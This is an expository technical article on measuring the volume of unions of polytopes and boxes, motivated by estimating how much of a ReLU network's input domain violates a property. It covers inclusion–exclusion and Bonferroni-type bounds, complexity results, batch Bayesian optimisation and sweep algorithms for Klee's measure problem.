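# Measuring the volume of unions of polytopes and boxes

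## How a network's failures become a union of polytopes

The volume of a union of sets is the volume of all the points that lie in at least one of them. If the sets share only boundary points, this is the sum of their separate volumes. If they overlap, the sum counts some points more than once, and the volume of the union can be much harder to find than the volume of any one set. Victor Klee studied the simplest case, a union of intervals on a line, in 1977, and the version for boxes in any number of dimensions is now called Klee's measure problem. The problem also arises outside geometry. Bringmann and Friedrich (2018), in *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects*, mention evolutionary optimisation, where researchers score a set of candidate solutions by the volume of a union of boxes with a common corner. Banerjee, Bal and colleagues (2026),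 in *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies*, mention automated reasoning, where the solutions of a formula built from linear inequalities form a union of polytopes. Such unions also arise from neural networks, where the sets contain the inputs on which a network does something it should not.

The points satisfying a linear inequality such as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1/2 form a half-space, which lies on one side of a flat boundary. A polytope is a bounded set of points satisfying finitely many linear inequalities. It is always convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A box is a polytope that is a product of intervals, one per coordinate, so its sides are parallel to the axes. Its volume is the product of its side lengths. In two dimensions volume is area, and most of the examples below are two-dimensional so that a reader can check them on squared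 paper.

A ReLU network is a neural network in which each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs the larger of z and zero. This output is written ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit". The unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

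f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Let the inputs range over the unit square, and require f ≤ 1/2 everywhere on it.

Two units have four on/off combinations. When the first is on and the second is off, x₁ is larger than x₂ and f(x) = x₁ − x₂. When the second is on and the first is off, x₂ is larger and f(x) = x₂ − x₁. Both are off on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where f is zero; the diagonal is a line, so it has no area. They can never both be on, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive. An activation region is the set of inputs that produce one on/off pattern. On each region the network is affine, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

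The violating set consists of the inputs in the chosen domain on which the network breaks the stated property. Below the diagonal that means x₁ − x₂ > 1/2, which cuts off a triangle with corners (1/2, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1/2). Its two short sides have length 1/2, so its area is 1/8. Above the diagonal lies the mirror image, with corners (0, 1/2), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1) and the same area. The violating set is the union of the two triangles, and its area is 1/4. (The strict inequality leaves out one edge of each triangle, but an edge has no area.)

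The union of these convex triangles is not convex. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both violate the property, with f = 1, but the point halfway between them satisfies it, with f = 0. A single system of linear inequalities can only describe a convex set, so it is natural to write this set as a union.

A standard verification tool applied to this network would return one counterexample and stop. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) argue that this result is too coarse for choosing between two networks that both fail somewhere, or for estimating how often a failure will occur. They define the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in the domain that violate the requirement, after rounding the inputs to a grid. Their worked example is another tiny network on the unit square, whose output is required never to drop below zero. On a grid with two decimal digits,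 8,951 of the 10,201 points fail, or 87.7%. A yes/no verifier would put the two-triangle network in the same class, although only 2,550 points fail on the same grid, or 24.998% (the exact share is one quarter).

For continuous inputs, volume replaces counting. In *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a quantitative property holds if the inputs that satisfy the requirement fill at least a fraction p of the domain's volume. One example is a network that assigns a car's position to one of four parking lots and must pick the first lot on at least 90% of that lot's area. If every input in the domain is equally likely, the fraction of the volume filled is also the probability that the requirement is met. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) treats the more general problem in which some inputs are likelier than others, so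 volume alone doesn't give the chance of failure.

To find how much of the domain fails, we have to measure volume among the inputs. Much of the earlier work on ReLU networks looked at outputs. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) computed the set of all reachable outputs, itself a union of polyhedra (sets like polytopes, but possibly unbounded), and checked whether it met an unsafe region. This determines whether a failure exists but not how much of the domain fails, because many inputs can lead to one output. In the two-triangle network, the outputs run from 0 to 1, and the forbidden ones, above 1/2, fill half of that range but come from only a quarter of the inputs.

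### The same recipe for any ReLU network

The same argument works for any number of units. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) sets out the steps for networks of any depth. In the first hidden layer, unit m switches where w_m·x + b_m = 0, with w_m its list of weights and b_m its constant, so fixing its state imposes one linear inequality on the input x. Once every unit's state is fixed, the off units output zero and the on units pass their sums through unchanged. The layer's output is then an affine function of x, and so is every sum that enters the second layer. Fixing the state of each second-layer unit therefore adds one more linear inequality in x. Repeating this for each hidden layer gives one inequality per hidden unit and a single affine formula for the network's output.

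If the property is a linear inequality on the output, then within a given on/off pattern, an input violates the property when it satisfies one further linear inequality. Combined with the inequalities that define the pattern and bound the domain, this makes the failures in that pattern a polytope, which may be empty. The violating set is the union of these polytopes over all patterns.

An example with two hidden layers shows how some inequalities become redundant. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) works through a network with three units in each layer. In one pattern, the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. The first layer requires x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0, and the third unit's condition, −x₂ ≤ 0, follows from the second. In the next layer the sums are x₂ − x₁, x₂ and 0, so the only new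 condition is x₂ > x₁. Since x₁ > 0 and x₂ > x₁ together imply x₂ > 0, these two inequalities define the whole region, where the output is −x₁.

Suppose a property requires this network's output to be at least −1/2 on the unit square. In the region just described, it fails where x₁ > 1/2, which is a triangle with corners (1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 1) and (1, 1). In the neighbouring region, where x₂ ≤ x₁, the output is −x₂ and the failures fill the mirror-image triangle. The two triangles share an edge and together form the square [1/2, 1]×[1/2, 1], so the recipe can return two polytopes where a single box would do. The total volume is still correct because the polytopes overlap at most on their boundaries, so their volumes add.

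Activation regions are always disjoint, because each input switches each unit either on or off (a sum of exactly zero counts as off). They are also convex, which Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call perhaps their most basic property. A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network is one affine function. It can contain several activation regions, for instance when an entire layer is off and the states of the other layers no longer affect the output, and it need not be convex. The two terms are often confused, and Stargalla and colleagues found six inequivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. The recipe above handles one activation pattern at a time, so each polytope it yields comes from a single activation region.

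Current tools list the activation regions where a network fails. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses ReLU networks to certify that a physical system settles to rest, and checks the required conditions separately on each activation region. In one of its illustrations, eight hidden units divide a square into sixteen regions, ten of which contain violations. This count doesn't give the failing area, because a region is listed even if only a small part of it fails. That part can have a curved edge, because one of the conditions combines the network's slope with the system's nonlinear equations of motion. The failing parts are polytopes when the property is a set of linear inequalities on the network's output, but otherwise they may not be.

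### Three overlapping rectangles

In both networks worked above, adding up areas was enough. Collections of polytopes from other sources often overlap, and so can the pieces inside one activation region when a property has several ways to fail. A small example of overlap will serve from here on. Take three rectangles:

- A = [0, 4]×[0, 2]
- B = [2, 6]×[1, 3]
- C = [3, 5]×[0, 4]

Each has area 8, so their areas sum to 24. Their union has area 17.

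The gap comes from points that lie in more than one rectangle. The cover number of a point is the number of given sets that contain it. The points of the unit square [3, 4]×[1, 2] lie in all three rectangles, so their cover number is 3. The points with cover number 2 fill an area of 5, and those with cover number 1 fill an area of 11. Counting each region once gives the area of the union, 11 + 5 + 1 = 17. Adding up the areas of the rectangles counts each region as many times as its cover number, which gives 11 + 2·5 + 3·1 = 24.

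Overlap is the only difficulty in this example, since there are just three sets and measuring each takes one multiplication. The activation regions of a large network do not overlap, but N hidden units have 2^N conceivable on/off patterns. Zhang and colleagues give this exponential growth as the reason why exact computation of the relevant input set is intractable at scale, even though many patterns may never occur. For a network with 20 hidden units, Xu and colleagues counted 91 regions in a square, compared with about a million conceivable patterns. A single polytope in a few hundred dimensions involves neither overlap nor a long list of sets, but its volume may still be too hard to compute.

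A union volume can therefore be hard to compute because a single piece is hard to measure, the pieces overlap, or there are too many to list. These difficulties vary independently, and methods often reduce one by increasing another. For instance, cutting the three rectangles into non-overlapping ones removes the overlap but lengthens the list. Calling a union volume "hard" or "easy" is informative only if it is clear which difficulty is meant.

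### Hardness and error

A problem is #P-hard (read "sharp-P-hard") if it is at least as hard as counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a Boolean formula. No polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, is known for any #P-hard problem, and finding one would prove P = NP. As Gunluk (2026) recalls in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the exact volume of even one polytope from its inequalities is #P-hard, already for a unit cube cut by a single half-space. However, a randomised algorithm devised by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan approximates the volume of a polytope in polynomial time.

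"Approximates" can refer to relative or additive error. An estimate has relative error ε if it lies between (1 − ε) and (1 + ε) times the true volume. It has additive error δ if it lies within δ of the true volume, however small that volume is. For the three rectangles, a relative error of 10% allows any answer from 15.3 to 18.7, while the sum of their areas, 24, is 41% too high.

The difference is hardly noticeable when failures are common. The obvious way to estimate a violation rate p is to draw N inputs uniformly from the domain, run the network on each, and report the fraction that fails. This requires no polytopes. The standard deviation of that fraction is √(p(1 − p)/N), which never exceeds 1/(2√N) in any dimension. With 10,000 draws it is at most 0.005. For the two-triangle network it is about 0.0043, or 1.7% of the true value of 1/4, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

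If p is one in a billion, ten thousand draws will almost certainly contain no failure, and the estimate will be zero. Its additive error is only a billionth, but a network that never fails would give the same estimate. The useful quantity is the standard deviation divided by p. For a single draw this is √((1 − p)/p), which, as *Safe Start* (2026) points out, grows without bound as p shrinks. Averaging N draws divides it by √N, so bringing it down to 10% takes roughly 100/p draws, here 10¹¹. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent rule of thumb that a failure probability of 10^(−r) needs 10^(r+2) samples for an error of 10%.

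Failures this rare can still matter. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) observe that if more than a billion people run AI agents at the same time, a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures. They study the randomness in a language model's output for a fixed prompt rather than a volume of inputs, but the sampling problem is the same.

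Someone who has a list of the failing polytopes can sample points from inside them, where every point is a failure, so the rarity of failures in the whole domain no longer matters. But getting the list is hard. A relative-error estimate of the failing volume can be zero only if the true volume is zero, so an algorithm that produced one directly from a network's weights would also decide whether the network fails on any positive volume of inputs. Marzari and colleagues note that even deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete.

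The usual goal for estimation is a fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS). This is a randomised algorithm that, for any ε the user chooses, achieves relative error ε with high probability in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. A success probability of 3/4, the figure Bringmann and Friedrich use, is enough because repeating the algorithm and taking the median of the answers raises the probability as close to 1 as desired.

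Many such algorithms work in the oracle model, where they don't use a set's inequalities and can make only three queries to each given set. They can check whether it contains a particular point, get its volume, and draw a uniformly random point from it. All three are easy for rectangle A. The point (5, 1) is not in it, its volume is 8, and a random point comes from drawing x₁ uniformly between 0 and 4 and x₂ uniformly between 0 and 2. For a general polytope, the first query is still easy because it only requires checking each inequality, but the other two have only approximate answers in high dimension. The oracle model leaves the work of measuring each piece to the queries and takes the list of pieces as given, so the algorithm itself has to deal with the overlap.

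## Inclusion–exclusion and its truncated bounds

The areas of the three rectangles A, B and C add up to 24, but their union has area 17. Inclusion–exclusion corrects such a sum by subtracting the overlap of every pair, adding back the overlap of every triple, and so on with alternating signs. The rectangles have these overlaps:

- A∩B = [2, 4]×[1, 2], with area 2
- A∩C = [3, 4]×[0, 2], with area 2
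- B∩C = [3, 5]×[1, 3], with area 4
- A∩B∩C = [3, 4]×[1, 2], with area 1

The pairs add up to 8, so the area of the union is 24 − 8 + 1 = 17.

For n sets, let S₁ be the sum of their volumes, S₂ the sum of the volumes of all pairwise intersections, and S_j the same sum over all ways of choosing j of the sets. Then

volume of the union = S₁ − S₂ + S₃ − … ± S_n.

The formula has one term for every non-empty selection of sets, or 2^n − 1 terms for n sets. This is 7 terms for three sets, just over a million for twenty, and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. Many terms may be zero, because a selection contributes nothing if its sets have no common intersection. The activation regions of a ReLU network overlap only at their boundaries, which have no volume, so only S₁, the sum of the individual volumes, is left. If a property has three ways to fail, each activation region contains up to three overlapping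 polytopes and needs up to seven terms, but no term combines polytopes from different regions.

When the sets are boxes, each term is easy to compute. The intersection of several boxes is either empty or another box, which runs in each coordinate from the largest of their lower ends to the smallest of their upper ends. Its volume is the product of its side lengths, so the only difficulty is the number of terms, which is 2^n − 1 for n boxes. The intersection of several polytopes is also a polytope, described by all their inequalities together, but computing its volume can be #P-hard, so each term can be hard to compute as well.

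Approximate volumes work poorly in the inclusion–exclusion formula because large terms of opposite sign have to cancel. If ten polytopes of volume 1 coincide, their union has volume 1, but the formula adds and subtracts 1,023 terms of size 1. An error of 1% in each term could therefore make the result wrong by more than 10.

### Stopping the sum early

We can save work by stopping after the first k sums. The result is an upper bound on the union volume if k is odd and a lower bound if k is even. These bounds are the Bonferroni inequalities, which Carlo Emilio Bonferroni published in 1936. The case k = 1 is the union bound of probability theory. For the rectangles, the first sum gives the upper bound 24, and subtracting the areas of the pairwise intersections gives the lower bound 16.

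The proof works one point at a time. Take a point with cover number m, at least 1, and let C(m, j) be the number of ways of choosing j things from m (zero if j is larger than m). The point lies in C(m, j) of the j-fold intersections, so the full formula counts it

C(m, 1) − C(m, 2) + C(m, 3) − … ± C(m, m)

times. By the binomial theorem, 1 minus this expression equals (1 − 1)^m = 0, so the formula counts the point exactly once. This is the short textbook proof of inclusion–exclusion in *Algebraic and geometric methods in enumerative combinatorics* (2014).

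Pascal's rule, C(m, j) = C(m − 1, j − 1) + C(m − 1, j), splits each term of a truncated sum into two parts. Because the signs alternate, the second part of each term cancels the first part of the next. Only the first and last parts remain, so after k levels the sum counts the point 1 + C(m − 1, k) times if k is odd and 1 − C(m − 1, k) times if k is even. Since C(m − 1, k) is never negative, stopping at an odd level never undercounts a point, and stopping at an even level never overcounts one. The table shows the counts for the rectangles.

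| Cover number | Area | Count after S₁ | Count after S₂ | Count after S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Resulting total | | 24 | 16 | 17 |

The lower bound of 16 is too small by exactly the area of the central square, because points there have a net count of zero after the first two sums. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler, Karp and Ross, 2025) proves the same identity for random events, with the truncation error equal to the expected value of C(m − 1, k), where m is the number of events that occur.

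The error depends on how deeply the sets overlap, not directly on how many there are. If no point lies in more than k sets, k levels give the exact answer. For a hundred boxes where no point lies in more than three, this takes 166,750 terms, which a computer can add easily. When overlap is rare, even the first level may be enough. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) applies the first two bounds to a search that makes L tries, each with a 2^(−n) chance of success. If the tries are independent and their chances add up to 1%, the probability of at least one success is between 0.995% and 1%.

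Heavy overlap ruins the bounds. Take n identical boxes of volume 1, so that every covered point has cover number n. For ten boxes, the successive partial sums are

10, −35, 85, −125, 127, −83, 37, −8, 2, 1.

The true volume is 1, so a lower bound of −35 is useless. Including higher-order intersections increases the error until about halfway through the expansion. With a hundred identical boxes, the error peaks at about 5 × 10²⁸.

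### Better bounds from the same volumes

The pairwise volumes of the ten identical boxes are enough to determine their union, even though S₁ − S₂ gives −35. The trouble is in the coefficients. For any whole number t ≥ 1, the expression

2S₁/(t + 1) − 2S₂/(t(t + 1))

is also a lower bound on the union volume. At a point with cover number m, it falls short of 1 by (m − t)(m − t − 1)/(t(t + 1)). The numerator is a product of two consecutive whole numbers, so it can't be negative. Setting t = 1 gives back the Bonferroni bound. The best choice is 1 plus the whole-number part of 2S₂/S₁, which is 10 for the ten boxes, and the bound is then exactly 1. For the three rectangles the best t is 1, so the bound stays at 16. This is the Dawson–Sankoff bound, which *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) describes as the closest lower bound available from S₁ and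 S₂ alone.

The matching upper bound, due to Kwerel, is S₁ − 2S₂/n. It holds because a point in m of the n sets contributes m − m(m − 1)/n, which is at least 1 for every m from 1 to n. The bound gives 18.67 for the rectangles and is again exact for the identical boxes.

Adler and colleagues extend the idea to deeper truncations. They show that for n events, the error after k levels is at least (k + 1)/n times the next sum, S_{k+1}, so correcting the bound by that amount keeps it valid. Their example has six events with probabilities from 0.19 to 0.24, whose pairs and triples have the same probabilities as if the events were independent. Stopping after two levels gives a lower bound of 0.5975 on the probability of the union. Adding half of S₃ raises this to 0.6965, and using the individual triples instead of their sum raises it to 0.7032. Their table also lists 0.7871 for a method that averages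 over random orderings of the events, but this must be a slip, because six fully independent events fit the data and their union has probability 0.766. The method's own formula gives about 0.701.

Individual volumes help with pairs too. Draw a graph with one node per set, and choose a spanning tree, which is a set of n − 1 edges that connects all the nodes without forming a loop. Then

volume of the union ≤ S₁ − (sum of the pairwise overlaps along the tree's edges).

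To see why, take a point that lies in m of the sets. The tree's edges between those m nodes form no loop, so there are at most m − 1 of them, and the right-hand side counts the point at least m − (m − 1) = 1 time. Any tree gives a valid bound, and the tree with the largest total overlap gives the tightest one. As *Adaptive Inference in Multivariate Nonparametric Regression Models Under Monotonicity* (2020) notes, a greedy algorithm can find that tree. Kruskal's method, for instance, takes the pairs in order of decreasing overlap and skips any that would close a loop. Hunter published the bound in 1976 and Worsley in 1982.

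For the rectangles, the best tree joins B to C (overlap 4) and A to either of them (overlap 2), so the bound is 24 − 6 = 18. For sets of arbitrary shape, no bound that uses only the areas of the sets and their pairwise overlaps could be tighter, because the union has area 16 plus the area of the triple overlap, which could be anything from 0 to 2 given these areas.

A row of overlapping strips shows why the choice of tree matters. Take four rectangles of height 1 over the intervals [0, 2], [1, 3], [2, 4] and [3, 5]. Their areas add up to 8, each adjacent pair overlaps in an area of 1, and their union has area 5. The chain that joins each strip to the next gives a bound of 8 − 3 = 5, which is exact. An earlier bound by Kounias allows only star-shaped trees, in which one set is joined to all the others, and gives 6. Kwerel's bound gives 6.5.

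The bound from the best tree is never worse than Kwerel's bound. A tree has n − 1 edges out of n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so by symmetry each pair appears in a fraction 2/n of all spanning trees. The total overlap of a tree therefore averages 2S₂/n, and the best tree has at least that much. The robot-navigation work also computes a version that always uses the chain of consecutive events. This version needs only n − 1 pairwise probabilities instead of all n(n − 1)/2.

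According to *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020), Worsley proved that the tree bound is the best possible from pairwise data when every pair outside the tree has zero overlap, but in some other cases pairwise data allow a tighter bound. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) reports that Tomescu (1986) and Bukszár and Szántai (2002) extended the approach to intersections of more than two sets.

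### How many levels are needed

Suppose we know the volume of every intersection of up to k sets and may combine these volumes in any way. Nathan Linial and Noam Nisan found in 1990 that a k of about √n is both necessary and sufficient for a good approximation of the union's volume for any family of n sets.

Polynomials explain where the square root comes from. A weighted sum a₁S₁ + … + a_kS_k counts a point with cover number m

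p(m) = a₁C(m, 1) + … + a_kC(m, k)

times, which is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It is zero at m = 0, and for a good approximation it should be close to 1 at every m from 1 to n. The Bonferroni polynomial equals 1 exactly up to m = k and then shoots off towards plus or minus infinity. A better choice spreads a small error over the whole range, as the Chebyshev polynomials of approximation theory do. But a polynomial of degree k that stays bounded over an interval of length n can't have a slope much greater than k²/n. Since p has to climb from 0 to nearly 1 in a single step, k² must be at least comparable to n.

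*Computing the probability of intersection* (Barvinok, 2025) states that the relative error is at most a constant times e^(−2k/√n) once k is at least of order √n, and that with fewer levels the known volumes can leave the union volume uncertain by a factor of order n/k². For k = 1, for example, n sets of volume 1 may be identical or disjoint, so their union can have any volume from 1 to n. More computation cannot remove this uncertainty without more information about how the sets overlap.

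Even √n levels can be too many in practice. For 100 sets, the first ten levels involve about 19 trillion intersections. This is far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰ in the full formula, but for polytopes each intersection is a separate volume problem.

Jeff Kahn, Linial and Alex Samorodnitsky refined the result in 1996 by showing that for any k, the additive error (for probabilities) can be as small as e^(−ck²/(n log n)), where c is a constant, and that this is close to the best possible. They also showed that far fewer levels determine the exact number of solutions to a DNF formula, which is an OR of terms, each an AND of variables or negated variables. The solutions form a union with one set per term, and for a formula in n variables, the solution counts for all combinations of up to log₂ n + 1 terms are enough. However, Barvinok notes that it isn't clear how to compute the total from those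 counts.

Barvinok's theorem applies when each set is very small, restricts only a few coordinates, and shares coordinates with at most Δ other sets. It then needs only a number of levels proportional to ln(n/ε), with a constant that grows exponentially in Δ. If each set restricts two coordinates and Δ is 5, each set can fill at most about one part in 11 million of the domain. The theorem bounds the relative error in the volume of the region outside all the sets, which for a network would be the inputs that satisfy the property. The relative error in the volume of the failures may still be large, because they may fill a tiny fraction of the domain.

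### When geometry shortens the formula

The exact formula for the strips above adds four areas and subtracts three overlaps of neighbours, so it has seven terms instead of fifteen. It is exact because wherever two strips overlap, every strip between them covers the same points. *Simplifying inclusion-exclusion formulas* (Goaoc, Matoušek and colleagues, 2012) opens with an example of three sets in which the overlap of the first and third lies inside the second. The triple term then cancels the term for that overlap, leaving five terms instead of seven.

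Naiman and Wynn developed a general theory of such shortcuts in the 1990s. Their formulas keep the inclusion–exclusion terms for only some selections of the sets. If a selection is kept, so is every smaller non-empty selection within it. We can picture the kept selections as a shape, with nodes for single sets, edges for pairs, filled triangles for triples, and so on. For each point in the union, the sets that cover it form a part of this shape, and the shortened formula counts the point as many times as that part has nodes, minus edges, plus triangles, and so on. This number is the part's Euler characteristic, and the formula is exact if it is 1 for every point in the union. A tree and a filled triangle (3 − 3 + 1) both have an Euler characteristic of 1, but a hollow triangle has 3 − 3 = 0.

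In an abstract tube, each of these parts can shrink continuously to a point, which is a slightly stronger condition. Under this condition, truncating the shortened formula still gives alternating upper and lower bounds, as in the Bonferroni inequalities.

For balls, the formula can need far fewer terms. If the balls have equal radius, the list can come from the Delaunay triangulation of their centres, which joins two centres when the regions of space closest to each of them share a boundary. In the plane, a triangulation of n points has at most 3n − 6 edges and 2n − 5 triangles, so the formula needs at most 6n − 11 terms. A hundred discs therefore need at most 589 terms, however heavily they overlap. Computational biologists use inclusion–exclusion formulas to compute the volumes of molecules, which they model as unions of balls.

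Abstract tubes also exist for half-spaces. Kuriki, Miwa and Hayter (2011), in *Abstract tubes associated with perturbed polyhedra*, construct them by linear programming and use them to find the probability that a normally distributed point falls in a polyhedron. The points outside a polyhedron form a union of half-spaces, one for each inequality they can violate, so subtracting the probability of that union from 1 gives the probability of the polyhedron. This method measures a single polyhedron and doesn't provide a short formula for a union of many.

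For some families of boxes, the inclusion–exclusion formula can't be shortened. Take the unit cube in n dimensions and let the i-th box be the half where x_i ≤ 1/2. For any choice of boxes, some point of the cube lies in exactly those boxes. By an argument of Goaoc and colleagues, the full formula with 2^n − 1 terms is then the only inclusion–exclusion formula that holds for every measure. The volume of the union is still easy to find. The boxes miss only the corner where every coordinate exceeds 1/2, so the volume is 1 − 2^(−n). A long inclusion–exclusion formula therefore doesn't prove that a volume is hard to compute.

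For n arbitrary sets, Goaoc and colleagues relate the length of the formula to m, the number of non-empty regions in the sets' Venn diagram, where each region contains the points that lie in exactly the same sets. Some formula always has at most m terms, but its coefficients can be huge. In one of their families, the largest coefficient for a hundred sets is 4¹⁹, or about 270 billion, so a tiny error in one volume could produce an error larger than the answer. They prove that another formula has only 1 and −1 as coefficients and at most m^(c·log² n) terms, for some constant c. This bound is below 2^n when m is small, but it grows faster than any polynomial in m. Anyone who can list and measure the m regions can add up their volumes instead, so the shorter formula is useful only if intersections are easier to measure than regions. This may be true for polytopes, since intersections of convex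 sets are convex and the regions often aren't.

### The cost of a batch in Bayesian optimisation

Researchers have measured how quickly the number of inclusion–exclusion terms becomes a practical problem in Bayesian optimisation, where engineers tune an expensive system by fitting a statistical model to past trials and using it to choose the next ones. When there are several objectives, such as a car's mass and two measures of crash damage, each trial gives a point with one coordinate per objective. This point "dominates" the box of worse outcomes between it and a fixed reference point. The volume of the union of these boxes, called the hypervolume, measures how good the trials are as a group. A natural way to choose new trials is to maximise the expected increase in hypervolume.

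*Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2020) uses inclusion–exclusion to choose a batch of q trials to run at the same time. The boxes of the new trials overlap, so their separate volume increases can't just be added. The method divides the space not yet dominated into K disjoint boxes and applies inclusion–exclusion to the q new trials within each. Every intersection is a box whose upper corner takes the smallest value in each coordinate. The model gives only a probability distribution for the results of the new trials, so the method repeats the calculation for N random samples, for a total of K × N × (2^q − 1) box volumes.

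They expected q to be small, and a graphics processor can compute many of the volumes at once. On a vehicle-safety problem with three objectives, choosing a batch took the following times:

| Batch size q | Terms per box and sample | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 15 | 54.3 |
| 8 | 255 | 255.7 |

The running time grew about 25-fold while the number of terms grew 255-fold, because the processor did much of the work in parallel. Parallelism helps only until the cores are all busy or the memory is full.

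A year later, Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, removed inclusion–exclusion from the calculation. They were already choosing the trials in a batch one at a time, keeping the earlier choices fixed. The increase from the first i trials is the increase from the first i − 1 plus what the i-th adds. So after each choice, they add the new trial's sampled results to the dominated region and cut the remaining space into disjoint boxes again. Computing what the next trial adds then takes only one box volume per piece. They store the pieces and reuse them while searching for the best next trial. For the same samples, both methods give exactly the same value, but the new one's computation grows polynomially with q.

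On a car side-impact problem with four objectives, the old method ran out of the processor's 16 gigabytes of memory for a batch of q = 8. The new one took 683 seconds for q = 8 and 2,480 seconds for q = 32. On the vehicle-safety problem, the old method was still faster for q = 8 in the 2021 tests, taking 71 seconds against 169, although the new method also averages over noise in the past measurements. With n past trials and M objectives, the new method may have to handle on the order of (n + q)^M pieces for each sample, so the computation it needs still grows exponentially with M, the dimension of the boxes.

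## Exact volume of a union of boxes in fixed dimension

Inclusion–exclusion uses only the fact that intersections of boxes are easy to measure. We can also sort the ends of the boxes along each axis, which reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in the number of boxes n when the dimension d is fixed, however heavily the boxes overlap.

The simplest way to use the sorted ends is to draw a grid. The rectangles A, B and C have six different ends on the first axis (0, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6) and five on the second (0 to 4). Lines through these ends divide [0, 6]×[0, 4] into 5 × 4 = 20 cells. Each cell lies entirely inside or outside the union, so adding up the areas of the cells inside gives the union's area, 17. But n boxes can produce (2n − 1)^d cells, which is about 8 trillion for 10,000 boxes in three dimensions. Better algorithms find the volume without visiting every cell. A running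 time of O(n²) means at most some constant times n² steps, where the constant may depend on d.

### Sorting and sweeping

In one dimension the boxes are intervals. Klee's method of 1977 sorts them by their left ends and scans them once, keeping track of the furthest right end so far. Each interval adds only the part that lies beyond that point. On the first axis, for example, the three rectangles occupy the intervals [0, 4], [2, 6] and [3, 5]. The first adds 4, the second adds 2 and the third adds nothing, so the union has length 6. Sorting takes O(n log n) steps and the scan takes n, so the whole method takes O(n log n). Klee asked whether a faster method exists, and Michael Fredman and Bruce Weide answered no in 1978.

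Jon Bentley extended the idea to rectangles, also in 1977. His algorithm sweeps a vertical line across the plane from left to right. The set of rectangles the line crosses changes only when it reaches a rectangle's left or right edge. Between two consecutive edges, the covered part of the line stays the same, so the union's area in that strip is the covered length times the strip's width.

| Strip | Rectangles crossed | Covered part of the line | Length × width | Area |
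|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | A | [0, 2] | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| 2 to 3 | A, B | [0, 3] | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| 3 to 4 | A, B, C | [0, 4] | 4 × 1 | 4 |
| 4 to 5 | B, C | [0, 4] | 4 × 1 | 4 |
| 5 to 6 | B | [1, 3] | 2 × 1 | 2 |

The areas add up to 17. Scanning all the intervals again for every strip would take about n² steps. Since only one rectangle enters or leaves at a time, updating the covered length with a segment tree is faster. This is a binary tree whose root represents the whole range on the second axis, here [0, 4]. The root's children represent [0, 2] and [2, 4], and their children represent the four unit intervals. Each node has a counter and a covered length. To insert an interval, we split it into the largest tree intervals that fit and add 1 to the counter of each. A node's covered length is the full length of its interval if its counter is positive. Otherwise it is the sum of its children's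 covered lengths, or zero if it has no children.

The sweep starts by inserting A's interval [0, 2], which is a single node, so the root's covered length is 2. At 2 the line reaches B, whose interval [1, 3] splits into [1, 2] and [2, 3], and the covered length rises to 3. At 3 it reaches C, whose interval is the whole range, so the root's counter becomes 1 and the covered length rises to 4. At 4, A leaves and the counter of [0, 2] returns to zero. That node's covered length drops to 1, but the total stays at 4 because C covers the whole range. When C leaves at 5, the root adds up its children's covered lengths, 1 + 1 = 2, which is the length of B's interval.

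An interval splits into at most about 2 log₂ n tree intervals, so each update takes O(log n) steps and the whole sweep takes O(n log n).

In three dimensions, we can sweep a plane through the n boxes and solve a two-dimensional problem for each slice between consecutive events. This takes O(n² log n) time, according to Künnemann's *A tight (non-combinatorial) conditional lower bound for Klee's Measure Problem in 3D*. Jan van Leeuwen and Derick Wood removed the logarithmic factor. In d dimensions, the sweep takes O(n^(d−1) log n) time. It repeats a lot of work because it solves each slice from scratch, even though consecutive slices differ by only one box.

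### Dividing space so that every box is a slab

In 1988 Mark Overmars and Chee-Keng Yap reduced the exponent from d − 1 to d/2. They kept the sweep and updated the area of a changing set of rectangles as it moved, as the segment tree does for intervals. To do this, they divided the plane into cells in advance so that no rectangle has a corner inside a cell.

One way to build such a partition for n boxes in three dimensions is to first project them onto the plane, which gives n rectangles with 2n vertical edges. We then divide the plane into about √n columns, each containing at most 2√n of these edges. The edges in a column have at most 4√n endpoints, so cutting the column horizontally at each endpoint produces O(√n) cells, or O(n) cells over the whole plane.

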